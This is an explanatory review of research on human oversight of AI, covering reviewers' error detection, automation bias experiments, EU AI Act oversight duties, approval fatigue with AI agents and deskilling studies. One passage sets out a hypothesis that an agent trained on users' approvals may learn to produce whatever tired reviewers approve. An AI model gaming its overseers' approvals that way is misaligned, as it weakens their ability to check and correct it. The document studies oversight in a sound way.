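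Suppose an insurer's AI handles 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches 10 of those and also stops 49 that the AI got right. If her manager tells her to be more suspicious and her false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, she catches about 16 errors and stops 196 correct claims. Her d′, which measures how well she can tell right from wrong claims, has not changed, because she has only lowered her threshold for stopping a claim. If she keeps her original threshold and the AI improves until only 2 claims in 1,000 are wrong, she still stops about 50 correct claims and catches one error.

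How often a reviewer overrules an AI is a poor measure of her skill. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some radiologists rejected half of the blood clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The radiologists who rejected more may have been better at spotting false alarms, or they may only have wanted stronger evidence before accepting a flag. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which patients actually had clots.

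### Independent evidence, time and authority

A reviewer's sensitivity (d′) rises when she has more evidence or reads it better. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use the standard result that the squares of the d′ values add up when two sources of evidence are independent. Say the handler has a d′ of 1.645 from reading a claim, and the garage's record of the damage is just as informative. With both, her d′ is the square root of 1.645² + 1.645², or 2.33.

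| False-alarm rate | Errors found from the claim alone | Errors found from the claim and the garage record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 79% | 93% |

She gains all of this only if the garage record is independent of the claim. If she asks the AI that computed a payment whether the payment is right, she gets hardly any new evidence. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

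Knowing how a piece of work fits the whole should raise a checker's sensitivity when it gives her information that the piece itself doesn't. The earlier claim that the handler remembered, for example, came from a different customer, so it was independent evidence about the new one. Such knowledge should do little to help a checker catch a wrong sum, which she can find by adding up the figures again.

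Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is knowing enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it. She also needs self-control, which a dull enough job can take away, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. The researchers leave competence out of the definition because they see it as what makes a person likely to meet the conditions.

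They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On that view, a handler who signs for two hundred claims a day without time to read them lacks the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, even if her employer holds her liable for every one. The team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists arrived at the conditions by argument, not by an experiment that varied them.

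Subject knowledge and knowledge of the whole both belong under epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues divide that condition into three practical questions: whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. They warn that monitoring suffers when information is "fragmented across systems". Two conflicting claims on different screens are an example. Neither framework requires the overseer to have done the surrounding work herself.

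Even people who know their subject may not have enough time to catch an AI's mistakes. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge, or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. Both approaches require some idea of where the errors will be.

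An overseer's authority can exist only on paper, as with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody considers. They add that accountability can make an overseer more careful, but can also discourage her from overruling a system if she has to write a report each time. An overseer who sees the system's answer before forming her own view tends to notice whatever agrees with it. They mention two remedies, which are making people think about the case for a while first or withholding the AI's answer until they have decided. Both take up some of the time that the AI saves.

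### How programmers missed defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed the process step by step, beginning with interviews with 12 regular AI users. Several realized only later that they had accepted work without properly examining it. One of them started paying attention again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Thirty-six people then each received six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, and an AI agent that wrote the code. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a "silent defect" that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, and one that visibly failed those checks, with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

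Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with this task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
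| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted testing. The largest drop-off was between people who did some kind of check and people who did a relevant one. In 23 cases, people reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal that, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To detect the defect, people had to guess what might be wrong before they saw any sign of it.

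In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was no guide to whether they had caught it. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone to repairs. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught it. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably show whether they had caught the defect, so an employer can't easily tell from activity whether someone is really checking.

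Subject knowledge seemed to matter. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that an overseer mainly needs to be familiar with AI. But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced.

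After participants saw their first-round results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Overseers at work rarely get this feedback, because nobody tells them which of the outputs they approved were wrong. A visible failure also seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. That comparison included only six people, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

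The success rate also ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so a reviewer's d′ depends on the kind of error as well as the reviewer. The study doesn't show how much integration skill matters, because each task was a single function with all its requirements in one short brief. People missed most of the silent defects even though they had all the information they needed.

Professionals can miss most of an AI's mistakes even in their own field. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians missed omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

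### When people and AI work together

If people catch so few errors, adding a person might not improve an AI's results at all. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

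Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but results with newer kinds have been broadly similar. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations trailed the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

These figures suggest that when the AI is better than the person, a human reviewer's changes lower accuracy on average. But Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching a better joint result than the person or the AI could alone. The meta-analyses test only the last. A doctor who stops one fatal dose but makes ten trivial messages slightly worse may lower the average score and still be worth having. The results also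 vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

Later work with chat models is more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly on their own and did much better with an AI's help. People working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. But they worked on the problems with the AI, whereas an overseer often sees only a finished answer.

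Feedback may explain some of the variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the reanalysis, explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better joint results when participants also learned whether those answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. Because this compares different studies, other differences between them may explain the pattern. The pattern is consistent with the improvement among Dissanayake's programmers once they had seen their results.

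### Reviewers who know the surrounding work

None of this shows whether knowing the surrounding work helps an overseer check one piece of it. Few experiments compare reviewers who have that knowledge with reviewers who don't. The closest ones come from radiology, where the patient's history gives the reviewer that context.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients under four conditions. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared each assessment with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

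Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists 4.0 percent closer to the specialists, a small gain of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 where the typical gap was 0.22. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, so some of the gain may only reflect that both groups had the same information. The AI's predictions didn't help on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain.

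Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. Given these errors, the best arrangement would have either a radiologist or the AI read most patients' X-rays alone, and would show radiologists the AI's prediction for only a few. Hospitals would do the opposite if they had a radiologist check every AI reading.

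On average, the patient's history helped about as much with the AI's prediction as without it. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, by contrast, radiologists used the history less once they could see the AI's answer. Some drop in the history's value is reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for it to add. But the drop was about 2.6 times as large as that would justify, and it appeared in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists.

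Observational data also suggest a modest benefit from clinical context. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' written reasoning, readings that mentioned the clinical context were accurate 29.4 percent of the time, against 24.9 percent for the others. In a comparison by image, context helped on 29.4 percent of images and hurt on 26.7 percent. It helped most with conditions that the referral often names or strongly implies, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. Using a hint like that is very different from noticing a conflict that nobody has mentioned.

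All these radiologists received the context as information, ready for use, whereas the claims handler had picked hers up through her ordinary work. If information is enough, an employer can divide the work freely and give the overseer a better screen, but if the experience of doing the work matters, no screen will replace it.

An insurer could test this by randomly assigning some handlers to process whole claims for a few months and others to process one step each. It would then plant wrong sums, which are visible within a single claim, and conflicts between claims in the files both groups review. If the objection to task lists is right, the whole-claim group should have a higher d′ for the conflicts, with little or no advantage on the sums. Until someone runs such an experiment, the view that overseers depend on integration skill rests on the argument that some errors can't be seen in any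 single piece, on a small average effect of context in radiology, and on accounts of workplaces such as Cabot Bank.

### Overseers in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. She must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

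Articles 14 and 26 cover Sterz and colleagues' condition of causal power and much of their condition of epistemic access. But the knowledge that Article 14 requires of the overseer is mostly about the AI system. An overseer could understand the system's limits perfectly and still approve both drivers' payments. Employers have to decide for themselves whether "necessary competence" under Article 26 includes knowledge of the surrounding work. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers are to keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

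Employers have more time to work this out because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

To check its overseers' competence before then, an employer can plant known errors among verified cases and measure d′, as Gan and Gan propose. The test has to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the estimate for a reviewer whose true d′ is 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that means she could be catching anywhere from 31 to 69 percent of the errors. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 narrows the range to between 38 and 62 percent.

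## Attention when the remaining task is to monitor

An overseer who catches planted errors on a test may still miss the same errors at work. During the test she expects mistakes and looks for them, but at work she watches a system that is nearly always right, often while doing something else. Few employers create such a job deliberately. It is usually what remains after they decide, task by task, which work a machine should do.

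### The Fitts list

Engineers divided work this way long before anyone calculated exposure scores. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines in eleven statements. People seemed better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly or forcefully, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011) write in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that taking the list literally means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people.

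The list does not include watching a machine that rarely fails among human strengths, so a designer who followed it would not give that work to a person. But whenever a machine takes over a function, somebody has to make sure it performs that function properly, so the monitoring job grows. *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse automation, describes the operator's role in such cases as a by-product of decisions that designers and managers made without regard for human performance.

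The 1951 report already advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over from them. It recommended giving people active roles because activity keeps them alert. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of which functions end up automated, not as a method for designing jobs. It does well as a theory, because routine work has mostly gone to machines while diagnosis and planning have stayed with people. More detailed models can account for an operator's workload, or for control that passes back and forth, but each applies to a narrow range of systems. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list ignores motivation, fatigue and the connections between functions.

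This is a fair defence of Fitts, but an employer who uses a list to divide up work is using it as a method. The comparison has also changed since 2011, because language models now do a good deal of inductive reasoning and improvising. An employer who compared people with machines line by line today would give more work to the machine and leave people with more to monitor.

### What is left for the operator

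*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the jobs that automation leaves to operators in industrial process control. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls an "arbitrary collection of tasks". They also have to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

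Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

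Even with better attention, the operator couldn't check each decision as the machine makes it, because the company installed the machine because it does the job better than she does. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated the work because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is hard to say what standard she should use.

Taking over is also hard because someone who has only been watching may have no feel for what the process is doing when the alarm sounds. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel. Without it, an operator has to act on very little information while the process is behaving strangely. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three fields that depend on technology and concluded that these problems persisted even though the technology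 had become faster and more reliable.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that nobody can swap a machine for a person in one function and leave the rest of the job as it was, because people change their routines and skills to fit the machine. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) give an example in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. When hospitals introduced a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, the staff had to match sensors to channels, label them and rearrange the display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

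Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work well together instead of who does what. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of cooperation don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. An insurer does have to decide who writes the letters, but it can also ask what the claims handler will no longer see once she stops writing them. The Fitts list gives it no reason to ask that second question.

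### Steady automation and wandering attention

Bainbridge argued from experience and older research on vigilance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a flight simulation with an automated system that sometimes failed. The participants steered towards a target and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. The researchers warned them that the software would miss some faults, which they would have to catch themselves.

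Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For some participants the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 faults in every block for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After the fourth block, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People with the constant software caught far fewer, although both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without help.

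This is the standard demonstration of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system poorly because they trust it and turn their attention elsewhere. The constant group got little sign that anything was wrong, because a fault that nobody responded to corrected itself after ten seconds. When the researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

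In their 1993 paper on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap opened after about 20 minutes of automation. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The lapse therefore depends on having other work that competes for attention, and most people who oversee AI have such work.

This finding is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies to displays where almost nothing happens. Participants in the 1992 experiment had at least two faults to catch every ten minutes, and each session lasted only half an hour. Someone who watches for one bad payment a week may not do as well, even with nothing else to do.

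### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias consists of two kinds of error. An overseer makes an omission error by missing a problem that an aid fails to report, and a commission error by following an aid's advice when other evidence contradicts it. For *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed markers on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and gave instructions.

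Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka had told users that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. The table gives the average number of events that each group handled correctly. The unaided group's figure in the third row is calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
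| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid's users did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses when it was right and losing about 6 when it wasn't. The aid would have done net harm only if a mistake on one of the last twelve events was more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary one. That is quite likely for an overseer, because catching errors that the system doesn't report is the main reason for having one.

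In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction had no detectable effect. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six, with the usual training, to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. That is understandable, since people can check a wrong instruction but get no prompt to check when the system misses an event. On this evidence, the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for would help overseers question a system's output, but not notice what it omits.

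Experienced people have the same trouble. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion simulation with pairs of pilots. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. They were also pessimistic that training or instructions could prevent automation bias. Skitka's result for commission errors suggests that specific training can reduce the bias, but students who received it still followed wrong advice more than 40 percent of the time.

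### Losing track of the situation

A person can pay attention and still lack situation awareness, psychologists' term for knowing what is going on. In 1995 Endsley et al. automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then had the system fail. Operators with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought operators most likely lost awareness because they received information passively instead of working it out themselves. How much control an operator had over the task was a major factor in how much awareness she lost.

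Similarly, if an AI system had settled the first driver's claim, the claims handler could be wide awake when the second claim arrived but have nothing to compare it with.

One response is for people and machines to share control of each task, rather than assigning it to one or the other as the Fitts list does. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined such intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. For example, an insurer could have the AI propose two payments and require the handler to choose between them, although she might choose without reading the claim.

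### When it makes sense to check less

Calling reduced checking "complacency" assumes that people ought to check more, but people who check a reliable system less may be using their time well, since checks take time and often find nothing. Suppose the claims handler earns $40 an hour, takes five minutes to check a claim and catches half of the AI's errors, each of which would cost the insurer $500. If the AI gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, a check saves $5 on average and costs about $3.33, so she should check every claim. If the AI improves until it gets 2 in 1,000 wrong, a check saves only 50 cents on average, and checking every claim would waste the insurer's money.

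This objection explains some of the behaviour in the experiments. Skitka's students had a demanding steering task, and even a glance at a gauge took attention away from it. The students who used the aid also scored higher overall.

It fits other results less well. In the 1992 experiment, people whose software caught 56 percent of the faults should have watched the gauges much more closely than people whose software caught 88 percent. Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between them, though the groups were small. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often the aid's instructions were right, guessing about 82 percent when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still followed the wrong ones about two times in three.

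To make this calculation, the handler also has to know how often the AI is wrong, and she finds that out mostly by checking. If an update raises the error rate from 2 to 20 in 1,000, a handler who has stopped checking will learn of it from complaints, if at all, and a policyholder who was paid too much probably won't complain. The amount of checking that is best for the handler may also not be best for others, since she saves the five minutes and a customer may bear the loss. The sensible policy for a reliable system is therefore to check a random sample and every case where an error would be serious, which is a decision for her employer. A handler whose mind has drifted also checks less, but without choosing which cases to skip.

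### Approving an agent's work

Today's AI agents create this kind of monitoring work for anyone who uses them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person using an agent is usually also its overseer. She wants the job done but must also approve the agent's actions, while plans, tool calls and messages arrive faster than she can read them. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. They also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

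They argue that weak oversight could also feed back into the AI, which would be worse. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to oversee.

The position paper reports no new experiment, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of the evidence about tired approvers comes from users' own accounts. The experiment with programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* gives only weak independent support, since a visible failure may have made people check more carefully, but only for a short time.

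Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. Participants in the 1992 experiment did adapt when the software failed completely, and their monitoring improved. An agent's silent errors give the user no such reason to adapt.

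The remedies they suggest include breaks, rotation between tasks, having the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's, and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it as a whole. The last of these reduces fatigue but leaves fewer checkpoints. In the earlier three-step job, one final check left 90 errors per 1,000 jobs and a check after each step left 60. If the extra checks tired the reviewer so much that each caught 40 percent of the errors in its step instead of 60 percent, 90 errors would remain, the same number as with one final check.

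Like Gan and Gan, they recommend planting known errors in the output. Bainbridge had rejected a similar remedy because operators who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the employer tells the overseer afterwards which errors it planted, so that she learns what she missed without blaming the system. But the employer also gets a record of each worker's lapses, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that it could use such data to judge performance.

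### A lapse or a loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer", a phrase they use for both wandering attention and fading skill. Bainbridge treated the two problems separately, and they differ in how fast they develop and what repairs them.

Attention can lapse within a single session and can recover almost as fast. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of three flight tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back. Performance on that task showed no lasting decline. Knowledge of the situation takes longer to restore, which is why Bainbridge's operators arrived up to half an hour early. Skill fades without practice, and a reminder to concentrate won't restore it.

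If overseers' only problem is lapses in attention, an employer can keep dividing work by task and manage the lapses with alarms, shorter stints and fewer competing duties. But these measures won't teach overseers to tell a good payment from a bad one if they have lost that ability or never acquired it.

An insurer could test why a claims handler misses errors. It would plant a wrong claim in her normal queue, and later give her a few claims, with no other work, and tell her that one is wrong. If she misses the first error but finds the second, and the two are similarly difficult, her attention is the likely problem. If she misses both, she may lack information, so the insurer should repeat the second test with the related files open. If she still can't find the error with the files and time to read them, changing her schedule won't be enough.

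## Evidence on skill loss after AI assistance

Testing a claims handler without her software can show that she has lost a skill, but not that the software caused the loss. To establish the cause, the insurer also needs her score from before she used the software, or the scores of similar colleagues who never used it. Few studies make such comparisons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI, and it covered doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

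### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the camera's video. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial in which its use depended on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

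*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI software with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, higher than the unaided rate after its introduction but no higher than the rate before.

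Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI at these centres would have credited the software with a gain of about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had also been using it at other times.

Critics have offered several other explanations for the fall, including a heavier workload. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues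 can't rule this out, because they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so the two groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for.

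The detection rate of the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their rate was much higher to begin with, and unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average with or without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports the further objection that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was proportionally about the same as the drop in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so if the doctors were missing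 more, they were probably missing smaller growths.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may simply have changed their habits. If AI was the cause, a change of habits seems the most likely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. Doctors who get used to searching less with AI may also search less without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, but the effect on patients examined without AI would be the same.

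### Colonoscopy in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided performance over three years at a Japanese centre. The centre installed the detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In unaided examinations, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before the software arrived improved over the three years. Those who had found them in fewer examinations showed no significant change.

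An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of five millimetres or more. The seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for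 differences between patients, these doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 percent throughout.

Across all 13 doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI assistance were 0.95 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The same figure in Poland was 0.70, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, at least for polyps of five millimetres or more. The doctors could still have become worse at finding smaller polyps. The figures for the less experienced doctors are uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

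Pedersen and colleagues, who include the Polish study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggest that a difference in design could explain why the two results differ. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them for a lasting effect, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is only mildly reassuring about oversight, because most people who oversee AI will keep using it.

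AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors trained with and without AI, and those trained with it did better on quality measures. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference.

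All of these colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors spot a growth on a screen. Developers can automate that step because it can be separated from the rest of the examination, and researchers can measure it in thousands of patients because hospitals already record it. A doctor must also judge whether the findings explain the patient's symptoms and when, given her family history, she should come back. None of the studies tested whether doctors had become worse at these judgments.

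### Learning a programming library

The Polish doctors had learned their skill decades before they used AI, but people who start a job now may never learn the skills it requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

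The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

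Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to check code that AI has written. The gap was largest in debugging. The programmers without AI had made more errors while working and had to fix them unaided, so they had more practice at debugging. This comparison between question types was exploratory, but the result fits Gan's suggestion that people learn to evaluate work by producing it.

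Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
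| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who relied on AI to do their checking learned the least and took the longest. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been more curious or more able.

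The experiment was also short. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible and took the quiz right afterwards. A programmer who uses the library at work for a month may catch up. On the other hand, the assistant was a chat model from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people don't have to think about what to ask.

In a pilot of the quiz, participants scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code shown in other questions, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages. This was a sensible way to measure what each person knew about Trio, but it stopped people from comparing two pieces of material, a skill that matters for integration work. The claims handler caught the two conflicting accident reports by comparing them.

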